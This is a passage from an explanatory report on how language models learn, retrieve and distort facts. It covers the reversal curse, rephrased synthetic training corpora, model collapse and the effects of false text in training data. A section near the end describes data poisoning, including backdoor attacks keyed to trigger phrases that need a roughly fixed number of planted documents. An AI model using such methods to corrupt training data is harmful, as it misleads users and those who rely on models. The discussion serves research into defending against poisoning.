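Changing the order helped more than changing the words, and the two together nearly solved the problem. A single shuffle made things worse, probably because the birth date no longer always followed the name. Replacing pronouns with the full name also helped, and adding French translations raised accuracy to about 40%. The pattern was similar when Llama, an open language model, wrote the biographies in more natural prose.

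### Where the model stores the fact

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why order matters. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict a fact from the model's internal numbers at one point in a text. If it succeeds, those numbers already encode the fact. The researchers froze nearly all of the model, gave it a biography, and placed probes just before each of the six facts.

With one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the last position, just before the employer's name, where it was right nearly 100% of the time. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the facts before it. In the researchers' example, it had learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT works for Meta", rather than "Anya works for Meta". With five shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost always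 right at the first position, when the model had processed little more than the name.

This explains the results in the table. If the employer always comes fifth, the same four facts precede it in every wording and are a reliable clue to it. If the order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and the name is the only clue that always precedes it. Suppose the museum's page gives Morvik's birth date, then her university, then her birthplace. A model trained on copies of that page can complete the third sentence after seeing the first two, but a user's question about her birthplace supplies neither.

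A second probe used only the person's name as input. Across versions of the data, its accuracy closely tracked the share of questions the model answered correctly after fine-tuning. The facts the probe could predict from the name were the ones users could retrieve by asking a question.

### Why later fine-tuning doesn't repair it

Fine-tuning on questions teaches the model the form of a question and the kind of answer to give. It can also teach the model the answers for the people in those questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li let fine-tuning change every weight, the model learned the answers for the first half of the group almost perfectly. But the fine-tuning text never mentions the second half, so it doesn't connect those names to their facts. The researchers also tried changing the weights much less, in case fine-tuning was erasing memorised facts, but accuracy improved only slightly.

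The experiment shows that training the model on questions about other people doesn't fix the retrieval failure. A developer could still train it on new, varied text about the people it can't answer questions about, but that amounts to teaching it the facts again. A model that has memorised a page might also be able to recite it from the name to the birthplace, but fine-tuning on short answers doesn't encourage that.

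A model that fails in this way probably gives a false answer rather than no answer, because every question in the fine-tuning data had an answer. However, the researchers scored only exact matches and didn't report how often the model gave a wrong city.

### Varied text about some people helps others

A developer can't rewrite everything, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested what happens when only some people have varied biographies. They added 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled biographies each to the original group, who had one each. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed. With the biographies that Llama wrote, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probes showed that the model now also linked the original group's facts to their names. Training on the celebrities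 had apparently taught the model a general way of storing biographies.

The web has plenty of varied text about famous people, so this result suggests that a model might store Morvik's birthplace in a usable form even if only one page states it. But the effect was weaker when the two groups' biographies differed in format, such as when the original group's kept a fixed order or repeated the full name in each sentence and the celebrities' did not. When half of the training text came from Wikipedia and books instead, the model still struggled with questions about the invented people. The effect may therefore be stronger for a museum page that reads like an encyclopedia entry than for a catalogue record.

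### Putting the questions into pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models from the start on a mix of everyone's biographies and questions about half of the people. With one biography per person, a model trained this way correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, and 77.7% when Llama had written the biographies. Varying the wording of the biographies improved accuracy little in this setup.

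The researchers nevertheless have doubts about this method. The model first learned the answers to the questions in its training data, then got better at predicting the biographies of the same people. It learned the other half's biographies and answered questions about them only later. The researchers compare this to a student who works from past exam papers and then looks up the answers in a textbook. The correct answers about the second half are still evidence of extraction, since the model's training data had no questions about those people. It is less clear that the method would work with realistic data, because questions made up 80% of the training tokens and accuracy fell when the share was lower. Questions made up a far smaller share of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture.

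Allen-Zhu and Li still recommend moving some question-and-answer data into pretraining. Their results support doing so before the way the model stores facts becomes fixed, but they don't show how much data is enough.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Even if a model can retrieve a fact when given a name, it may be unable to retrieve it when given the description. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", each written in 30 paraphrases that kept the name and description in the same order. After training with the description first, the largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. After training with the name first, it gave the right description for a name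 50.0% of the time and the right name for a description 0.0% of the time.

The researchers also checked whether the model had learned the reverse fact too weakly to show it in an answer. For facts trained with the name first, they gave the model the description and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right name and to a random name from the data. They found no detectable difference. Adding other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that statements are often reversible, didn't help. The model could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failure is in what training stores rather than a general inability to reason.

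The training objective is a likely cause. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a sentence of the form "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B after A. A reverse question requires predicting A after B, which the sentence doesn't directly reinforce. Paraphrases don't change this unless some of them put B first.

Berglund and colleagues only fine-tuned existing models, but Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch. In Part 3.2 of their series (2023), they gave a model all six facts about a person and asked for the first name. Accuracy was near zero even after training on five shuffled biographies per person and on reverse questions about other people. Accuracy improved only when the biographies themselves gave some facts before the name.

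The pattern also appears in commercial models, although their training data is unknown. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified them 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent it had named, it answered correctly for 33% of them, with ten attempts allowed per question. Post-training may have made GPT-4 less likely to discuss private individuals, but Llama base models showed a similar gap.

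A model that has learned a fact in one direction can confidently state a falsehood when asked for it in reverse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 2, both now old models, which line of the US national anthem comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". Both gave the wrong line, although when given the correct line, both could say which one follows it.

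### Facts a model can state but not use

Part 3.2 also tested whether models can use a fact without first writing it down. Some could give a person's full birth date but not the birth year alone. The year comes last in the American date format, and these models apparently had to produce the month and day first.

Other questions required one simple step of reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li took a model that could recall nearly every birth date and 98% of majors, and fine-tuned it to say whether people were born in an even-numbered month. After training on 10,000 people, it was right 76% of the time for new people, where guessing would score 50%. When it wrote down the month first, it was right 94% of the time. They also tested which of two people had the higher-ranked major, using an arbitrary ranking of 100 majors. After training on 50,000 people, the model was right 54% of the time when it answered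 directly and nearly 100% when it wrote down the majors first. Training on written-out steps made little difference if the model had to skip them in the test.

GPT-4 showed a similar weakness. It had memorised the birth dates of a set of people from Wikipedia, but when it had to say directly which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was older, it was right only 52% of the time. A model can therefore give a false answer even when it has memorised both of the facts it needs. Assistants that write out their reasoning before answering can avoid many such errors.

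Writing out steps helps less with reversal, because the model must be able to recall an intermediate fact that leads to the answer. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by stating the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This works because Bible text on the web often has numbers both before and after the verses. Sentences in *Pride and Prejudice* have no such numbers, and GPT-4 produced the preceding sentence 0.8% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the following sentence.

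### Training on reversed text

If models learn facts only in the order the text states them, a developer can add text in the reverse order. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each document and a reversed copy of it. Reversing the word order turns "Edda Morvik was born in Tromsø" into "Tromsø in born was Morvik Edda". Entity-preserving reversal keeps names intact and gives "Tromsø in born was Edda Morvik". Another version, which takes less processing, cuts the text into segments of random length and reverses the order of the segments but not the words within them.

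The researchers gave the model all six facts from an invented biography and asked for the person's full name. Accuracy was 0% with ordinary training and with word-by-word reversal, but 99% with entity-preserving reversal. Word-by-word reversal let the model recall last names, which come first in the reversed text, but not full names in their normal order.

None of the methods worked when the model had to name a person from the birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other facts, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. The same problem appeared in the probes for employers in unvaried biographies. Reversal teaches the model to go from the facts to the name, but the model still needs varied text to connect the name to a single fact.

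The gains were much smaller in ordinary pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights on natural text and asked them about celebrities and their parents, with one attempt per question.

| Training | Parent from celebrity | Celebrity from parent | Average on nine general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens, normal order | 1.6% | 0.9% | 49.4 |
| 1 trillion tokens, normal order | 0.4% | 0.8% | 47.5 |
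| 1 trillion in each direction, names intact in 5% of the reversed text | 0.8% | 3.6% | 47.6 |
| 1 trillion in each direction, random segments | 1.2% | 1.6% | 48.8 |

The first model and the two reverse-trained ones used the same compute. Reversal with names intact quadrupled accuracy in the hard direction but halved it in the easy one and lowered general test scores by 1.8 points. This method did better than normal training on the same 1 trillion tokens, so it makes more sense for a developer running out of text than for one short of compute. All these accuracies are low. A larger model, or one trained with intact names in more than 5% of its reversed text, might benefit more.

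Models trained to fill in missing words can also do better. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. However, the BERT-style model in Part 3.1, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, often failed at ordinary questions. It tended to link the words of an answer, such as a city and its state, to each other rather than to the person's name.

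Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared such objectives on four reversal tests. Models succeeded only when training explicitly required them to predict the entity that answers the reverse question. Probes suggested that even then the models stored the two directions as separate entries. If so, these methods teach the reverse as an additional fact rather than giving the model a single fact it can use both ways.

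### From invented biographies to real corpora

Popular facts already appear on the web in many wordings and orders. A model trained on web text has processed "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital, Paris" many times, so the failures in these experiments should mostly affect rare facts. Berglund and colleagues similarly argue that variety in large corpora may hide the reversal problem for well-known facts, but not for the many facts that appear only a few times.

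He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, tested this on models trained on natural text. They counted how often names appear in Dolma, an 11-terabyte open corpus associated with the OLMo models. They chose relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage, and asked OLMo 2 with 32 billion weights to confirm true statements. When one spouse's name appeared over 100,000 times and the other's fewer than 1,000, the model confirmed 70.9% of marriages if the famous spouse came first in the question ("Is X married to Y?") and 45.0% if the obscure spouse came first. The gap shrank to 9 percentage points when the rarer name appeared between 10,000 and 100,000 times, and it disappeared when both names were very frequent.

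Smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families showed the same tendency. He and colleagues suggest that famous people are usually the subjects of sentences and so come first, which gives the model more training in that direction, but they didn't test this by changing the training data. The test also used only yes-or-no questions about true statements, so a model that is more likely to say yes when a question starts with a famous name would produce the same result. The effect varied between relations. For places that share a border, the model did about equally badly in both directions when one place was rare.

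The evidence on wording is less direct. Allen-Zhu and Li report that Jiang and colleagues confirmed their results on a pretrained 7-billion-weight Llama model, and that their own later work found similar results with 20 million invented people and a 1-billion-weight model. However, Chang and colleagues found that repeating a passage word for word in OLMo's training raised the probability of the right words even in reworded sentences, a milder failure than Part 3.1 would suggest. OLMo had already processed a great deal of varied text, which may have helped it as the celebrities helped the other group. The experiment also measured only word probabilities and didn't test whether the model could answer questions.

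For facts that few documents state, Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting the text before pretraining. A small language model can do this because the source supplies the facts. In Morvik's case, the most useful rewrites would be some that state her birthplace near the start and others that name Tromsø before Morvik. Five paraphrases that all keep the museum's order would probably help less.

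## Are corpora rewritten by language models good for factual accuracy?

Developers now use language models to rewrite trillions of tokens of web text, mainly to make training more efficient. Rewriting provides the varied wording that makes facts extractable from the trained model, but the rewriting model can also drop or change facts.

*BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes two ways to generate training text. In source rephrasing, a model restates an existing document, which supplies the facts. In the generator-driven approach, a model is given only a topic or some keywords and writes a textbook chapter or story from its own knowledge. If a museum's page gives Tromsø as the birthplace of the Norwegian botanist Edda Morvik, a model rephrasing that page can copy the fact, whereas a model asked for a chapter on Norwegian botanists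 will probably leave her out or guess where she was born.

### From web page to training text

A rephrasing pipeline first splits documents into chunks, because models drop details when they rewrite long passages. The WRAP method, introduced in *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024), limited each chunk to 300 tokens because longer ones often lost information when rephrased. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) used limits of 512 to 2,000 tokens, depending on the type of rewrite.

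Splitting a document into chunks for rewriting can separate a fact from the name it belongs to. If one chunk introduces Morvik and the next contains "she was born in Tromsø", a model that receives only the second chunk lacks the information to identify her. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the technical report on an open trillion-weight model, describes a pipeline that reduces this risk by rewriting chunks of about 256 tokens in order, with earlier text as context. The pipeline then joins the rewritten chunks.

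The prompt sets the style of the rewritten text. Maini, Seto and colleagues tried four styles: text for toddlers, Wikipedia-style prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions with answers. Su and colleagues rewrote low-quality pages in Wikipedia style to remove noise and errors. They also turned high-quality pages into question-and-answer pairs, condensed passages and lists of facts. They prompted the model to preserve concrete details such as numbers.

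A program then cleans the output, for example by deleting openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:". The Kimi team also compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with that of its source before training. Finally, developers mix the rewritten text with real text. Maini, Seto and colleagues used equal amounts of each, because rewritten text has few of the typos and odd symbols that will appear in a model's input when it is in use.

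### Faster training

Maini, Seto and colleagues rewrote 85 billion tokens of web text and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on the originals and the rewrites together. It averaged 49.4% on eight general tests, compared with 47.4% for a model trained on the originals alone and 47.3% for one trained on twice as much real text. They estimate that rephrasing makes pretraining about three times faster. The estimate excludes the rewriting, which took about 25,000 GPU hours, four times as many as training the model, but developers can reuse the rewritten text for other models.

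Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic comparison in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, with over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion weights. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on web text. The web text was unfiltered, so a developer who already filters carefully would probably gain less.

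The DatologyAI team reports a 7.7-fold speed-up for a model with 8 billion weights. But the team rewrote selected pages from a different corpus than its web-text baseline, so some of the gain may come from the choice of pages. DatologyAI also sells this kind of data curation.

A model whose scores on general tests improve faster during training doesn't necessarily recall facts better. The next table shows each project's average score and its score on MMLU, which comes closest of these tests to measuring knowledge. All the models had 8 billion weights. The two projects trained their models for different lengths of time, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

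| Change to the training text | Average of all tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC: low-quality pages rephrased | 52.5 → 54.0 | 48.2 → 47.1 |
| Nemotron-CC: four of eight copies of good pages replaced with rewrites | 55.8 → 56.7 | 53.4 → 53.6 |
| BeyondWeb: web text replaced with a mixture that includes its rewrites | 56.6 → 63.7 | 36.0 → 40.6 |
| BeyondWeb: Nemotron-CC's rewrites replaced with its own | 61.1 → 63.7 | 40.0 → 40.6 |

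MMLU improved less than the average in every row, and in the first it fell. Su and colleagues suggest that drops on some tests may be due to misinformation that the rewriting introduced, though they didn't check the rewritten text for accuracy. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so it doesn't test unaided recall.

### Rephrasing and closed-book recall

The Kimi team tested recall more directly with SimpleQA, whose questions have no answer options. The team continued training an early version of Kimi K2 in three ways and measured accuracy after each.

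| Text used for further training | Passes through the text | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiki text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

Each fact appeared about ten times in all three runs, so the number of exposures can't explain the difference. A single rewritten version repeated ten times produced 3.6 of the 5.2 points, so varied wording doesn't explain most of the gain. Using ten versions added only 1.5 points, which could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points with 4,326 questions.

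One rewrite may have helped because the model had processed the original wording earlier in pretraining. The rewritten text may also have stated the facts more plainly, or the rewriting model may have added facts. *Kimi K2* reports only accuracy, so the result is good evidence that rephrasing can improve recall, but not that it reduces hallucination.

Results on other knowledge tests are mixed. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) compared several rewriting methods on five world-knowledge tests, using a scale from 0 for random guessing to 100 for a perfect result. A model with 2.8 billion weights scored 36.5 when trained on filtered web text alone. Adding rewrites made with WRAP's Wikipedia-style prompt lowered the score to 35.3, while adding rewrites from ReWire, which uses a 70-billion-weight model, raised it to 37.7. Adding rewrites from RePro's own small models, which were trained to stay close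 to the source, raised it to 37.2 and 37.8.

Some of these gains may come from the rewriting model's knowledge rather than from the documents. In a test with smaller models, Yu and Xiong had a 30-billion-weight model write questions and answers about web pages. This method had the best world-knowledge score in the test, 23.0 compared with 21.2 for RePro. They think much of the gain probably came from facts the larger model already knew. Such a method could help with well-known facts without helping with Morvik, whom the larger model may never have encountered.

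WRAP's largest gain was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model trained only on WRAP's synthetic text scored 44.0, compared with 34.1 for one trained on the original web text. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model may have corrected misconceptions, but the format of the text probably mattered too. In a smaller experiment, models trained on question-and-answer rewrites scored 43.0, while those trained on Wikipedia-style rewrites of the same text scored 36.3. A rewriting model that replaces unlikely claims with familiar ones might also change a rare but true fact.

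### Textbooks written from a model's own knowledge

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known test of the generator-driven approach. According to *BeyondWeb*, early versions with fewer than 2 billion weights, trained on generated textbooks and web text, outperformed models up to ten times larger. Kang and colleagues report that the developers of a later version, Phi-4, credit synthetic data with improving reasoning in long training runs, where more web text adds little. The developers also acknowledge that synthetic data may leave a model with limited factual grounding and a greater risk of hallucination.

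One would expect this pattern. A textbook can explain a method of solving equations with many new examples, and a model can learn the method from them. No method can work out Morvik's birthplace, so a generated textbook can teach it only if the model that wrote the book had stored it. However, the phi models don't isolate the effect of textbooks, because their small size also limits how many facts they can store, and Phi-4's training text also included rephrased documents.

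The DatologyAI team tested whether the generator's knowledge contributes much. It trained one model on web text plus Cosmopedia, an open collection of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories, and another on the same web text plus plain summaries of it. Both averaged about 47% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for a model that saw the web text twice. Summaries helped nearly as much as Cosmopedia, probably because they also pack more information into each token. But none of the benchmarks included open-ended factual questions, so a difference in recall could have gone unnoticed.

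Kang and colleagues found textbooks less useful than rephrased text. Models trained only on textbooks predicted ordinary text notably worse than models trained on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds did not. The best share of rephrased text was around 30%, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in the smaller runs. These results measure loss, not factual accuracy, but Kang and colleagues warn that generated text can contain hallucinations and that using it at scale could embed misinformation in models.

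### Facts dropped or changed in rewriting

Yu and Xiong checked whether rewritten versions of 30,000 web documents supported, omitted or contradicted each key point in the originals. The rewriting method RePro preserved 95% of key points, so it omitted at most 5%. It omitted up to 92% fewer than WRAP and ReWire, the two methods that rely on prompting alone. If RePro omitted 2%, for example, the worse of those two would have omitted about 25%.

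Even 95% may be too optimistic for rare details. A page's key points are its main claims, which may not include a birthplace mentioned in passing, and condensing the text leaves less room for such details. When Su and colleagues asked for concise passages, 451 billion tokens of high-quality text became 158 billion. Some of the lost text was surely padding, but they didn't measure how many facts were lost with it. Like Su and colleagues, the Kimi team gives no error rate for its rewritten text, and it lists factual accuracy and hallucination among the open problems of synthetic data.

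Automatic checks can miss small but important errors. RePro trains its rewriting model with reinforcement learning, using one reward for quality and three for faithfulness. One of the faithfulness rewards uses BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A rewrite gets this reward if it scores at least 0.65 against the original. Replacing Tromsø with Bergen on a 300-word page would barely change the score. A better check for such errors would extract each name, date and place from the source and look for the same claim in the rewrite.

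Choosing a rewriting model by how much its rewrites improve training doesn't solve this problem either. The DatologyAI team found little benefit from using a model with 8 billion weights instead of 3 billion, and Kang and colleagues found none from using 70 billion instead of 8 billion. Both judged the rewrites by the general performance of models trained on them, which could improve even if some rare facts in the rewrites were wrong.

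Rewriting can also keep facts that filters would have removed. About 64% of the rewritten text that passed RePro's quality filter came from pages whose originals had failed it. If the museum's page is badly written, an ordinary pipeline might discard it and lose Morvik's birthplace, but a faithful rewrite could keep that fact in the corpus.

### When models train on other models' output

Rare facts can also disappear if each new model trains on text from the previous one, even when that text contains no errors. Errors can accumulate as well. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

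Suppose a corpus contains a million statements, and only one gives Morvik's birthplace. A perfect model learns how often each statement appears and writes a million new ones at the same average frequencies. The chance that none of them mentions her birthplace is about 37%. If the next model trains only on this output, it has no way to recover the fact. When a share q of such one-off facts has disappeared after some number of generations, the expected share after one more is

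e^(q − 1)

which gives 53% after two generations and 84% after ten. A fact stated 100 times would almost certainly survive all ten.

Unlike this example, real rephrasing pipelines start from real documents and usually keep real text in the mixture. If the museum's page remains in every training corpus, a model can learn the birthplace from it even if earlier models lost it. But adding large amounts of synthetic text on other subjects could space the fact's appearances too far apart for a model to learn it.

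The evidence on collapse in pretraining varies with the type of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment in which even 1% synthetic data harmed a small model trained on simple stories. In their own much larger study, they found no sign of collapse with rephrased text, and models trained on a mixture of rephrased and web text did better than those trained on web text alone. Mixtures with generated textbooks showed some of the decline that theories of collapse predict.

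However, Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of synthetic data and measured average loss. Obscure facts make up so little of any text that a model could lose many of them with almost no effect on that average. Neither their study nor the rephrasing projects tracked rare facts over several generations, so they don't measure how quickly such facts disappear. Keeping the original documents is still a sensible precaution, and it also preserves a version of facts like Morvik's birthplace that no model has altered.

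## How much does false content in the corpus matter?

A corpus that keeps the original documents also keeps their mistakes. If the museum's page wrongly gives Bergen as Edda Morvik's birthplace, a model that answers "Bergen" is repeating what it learned. If no page mentions her birthplace and the model still answers "Bergen", it has invented the answer. Cleaning the corpus can prevent repeated mistakes but not invented answers. Models invent answers even when their training data has no errors, though OpenAI expects higher error rates with realistic data.

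### A test of common misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test whether language models repeat falsehoods. They call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the training text makes it likely. The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies, and each targets a false belief that some people hold. They tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without checking them against the model.

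An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 output that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest output that you would have seven years of bad luck. Small models did well partly because their answers contained so little information, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers weren't possible. The larger models did better on control questions with the same syntax but no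 misconception, which supports the explanation that they had learned the misconceptions better.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, cite a 2022 follow-up in which truthfulness fell and then rose as models grew. They also point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. A model can therefore raise its score by learning to disagree, so a higher score is weak evidence of better knowledge.

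### Adding measured doses of false text

TruthfulQA can't prove that false text in the training data caused a false answer, because it tests finished models. To test whether false text has this effect, researchers add a known amount of it to the training data and compare the resulting model with one trained without it.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of medical misinformation in training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training data. Scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. Even 0.001% of a trillion-token corpus is 10 million tokens, or 10,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each.

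Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, varied the number of false statements in the training text. They continued pretraining existing models, so their experiments show how false text changes facts a model has probably already learned, not how it affects a model during its original pretraining. The training text included 465 true statements about the capital of each of 43 countries. For 11 of these countries, they added 100 to 1,000 false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For control models, they added the same number of true statements instead.

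After training, the researchers compared the probabilities of the false and true capitals on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally likely and higher values favor the false one. In the model with 0.5 billion weights, the average score rose from 0.17 with 100 false statements per country to 0.61 with 1,000. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, it rose from 0.43 with 500 to 0.57 with 1,000. The control models stayed below 0.1. Both models ranked the false capital first in 54.5% of cases with 500 false statements, slightly more than the 465 true ones, and in all cases with 1,000.

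A false answer can become much more probable without appearing in what the model writes. In a separate run, Tian and Rizoiu spread 999 false statements across all the target countries. The first token of the false answer had a probability of about 13% in both models, compared with less than 1% in the controls, but neither model wrote a false capital in response to any of 55 prompts. A test of written answers alone would have missed this change. With 1,000 false statements per country, however, the 1.5-billion-weight models began their answers with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts.

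The false capitals also affected decisions less than direct questions suggested. Tian and Rizoiu designed a game in which a fixed rule picks one of eight cities based on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. They tested eight models trained with 1,000 false statements per country. In direct comparisons, these models ranked the false capital first at least 95.8% of the time, but the rule picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models. Accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because the rule also picked other wrong cities more often.

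False statements made up about 21% of the training tokens at a dose of 500 and 35% at 1,000, far more than misinformation about one subject would in a real corpus. A second experiment used a smaller share of false content, taken from real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

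The false passages made up 1.76% of the tokens. Models trained on them mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure of 183. In a follow-up, models trained on passages that gave the correct number but described the charges as "arrests for arson" still claimed arrests in 58% of answers. Correcting only the number in a false story may therefore leave most of the story's effect on models. The experiment covered one story and three training runs per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

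### Does the number or the share of false documents matter?

Deliberate poisoning means planting text where developers are likely to collect training data. Some attacks teach a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Tian and Rizoiu cite work in which such attacks needed about the same number of planted documents whatever the size of the corpus. This may be because ordinary text doesn't contradict what the planted documents teach about the trigger.

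A false claim about France's capital, by contrast, is contradicted by every document that names Paris as the capital. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, where the errors followed one consistent false rule. The model gave the wrong solution a higher probability in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the training solutions were wrong, and in 90% when 80% were wrong. The balance between true and false statements on a subject therefore matters a great deal, and the share of false text in the whole corpus may be a poor measure of that balance.

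The number of false statements probably matters too, because a claim has to appear often enough for a model to learn it. Tian and Rizoiu's experiments can't separate the effect of the number from that of the share, since each added statement increased both.

Obscure subjects are the most vulnerable to false content. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* about "data voids", topics with so little written about them that a few misleading pages can dominate. If a dozen blog posts wrongly give Bergen as Morvik's birthplace, they outnumber the museum's page twelve to one, even though they make up a negligible share of the corpus. If the posts are independently worded, deduplication would probably keep them all.

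### What happens when sources contradict each other?

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data can still give the right answer when most sources are wrong. Suppose two pages correctly say Morvik was born in Tromsø, while one says Bergen, one says Oslo and one says Stavanger. The model's most common answer is Tromsø, at 40%. If all three wrong pages say Bergen, its most common answer is Bergen, at 60%. Scattered errors therefore do less harm than the same error repeated, even if the model has no bias toward true statements.

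Krestnikov tested whether models have such a tendency. Each mathematics problem in the main corpora appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were either random or followed a single false rule. To score a model, Krestnikov divided the probability it assigned to the correct solution by the combined probability of the correct solution and every possible wrong one. A model that only reproduces frequencies would score 50%.

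With random errors, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%, so it favored the correct solution somewhat. With a consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long. In a related experiment, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights scored about 55% to 57% with random errors and about 50% with consistent ones. Correct solutions were favored over one other consistent rule, but Krestnikov couldn't establish why.

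Comparing the correct solution with just one wrong alternative makes the tendency look much stronger. By that measure, the 86-million-weight model favored the correct solution in 87.4% of cases with random errors. This is partly because the probability of error is split among many wrong solutions, so each one has a low probability. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from the first version of the paper after they failed under better controls.

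Krestnikov also tested Wikipedia paragraphs, which depend less on rules than arithmetic does. The altered versions consistently swapped every name for another, such as Japan for France. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text ranked the original higher in only 46% to 49% of pairs. There is little sign that ordinary pretraining favors the truth when false claims agree with one another.

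### Learning which kinds of author to trust

Real sources differ in style as well as content, which could help a model tell them apart. Joshi and colleagues propose that models group authors who share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, into "personas". If authors who are right about one subject tend to be right about others, a model could learn a truthful persona and use it on subjects where it has less evidence. It would infer a persona from a question's wording and answer as that persona would.

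One test of this used Alpaca, an early assistant model. Before Alpaca began answering a TruthfulQA question, a probe applied to its internal activations predicted whether the answer would be truthful. The probe reached an F1 score of about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. According to human judges, the share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58%. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered it to 7%. Training on ordinary quiz questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. But on a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may therefore come from patterns specific to that test, such as how often the answer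 is "no".

A small experiment with arithmetic connects the effect to pretraining data. Joshi and colleagues invented operators, each with a true and a false meaning, and trained small models from scratch on equations labelled with their source. In one corpus, some sources were usually right about every operator and others were usually wrong. In another, each source was right about some operators and wrong about others. They then tested the models on an operator that certain sources had never used in the training data.

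When reliability was consistent across operators, the model predicted that a reliable source would use the new operator correctly. Without this consistency, there was no clear pattern, and the model predicted that even the most reliable source would use it incorrectly. So a model can learn which sources to trust, but only if reliability in the training data follows a pattern. Every equation in this experiment named its source, but a model trained on web text often has to infer the source from the writing.

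If the hypothesis is right, false claims written in an encyclopedic style may do more harm than the same claims in obvious clickbait. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that models might be using superficial features that tend to accompany true text.

### Quality filters do not check facts

Developers' quality filters also rely on features that accompany good text. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes a line-by-line filter. GPT-4o mini labelled low-quality lines in a sample of web pages, and the researchers trained a smaller classifier to label the rest. GPT-2 models trained on the filtered text scored higher on HellaSwag with up to 25% less data. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation of a short passage, so the higher scores are evidence that the filtered text was cleaner, not that it was more accurate.

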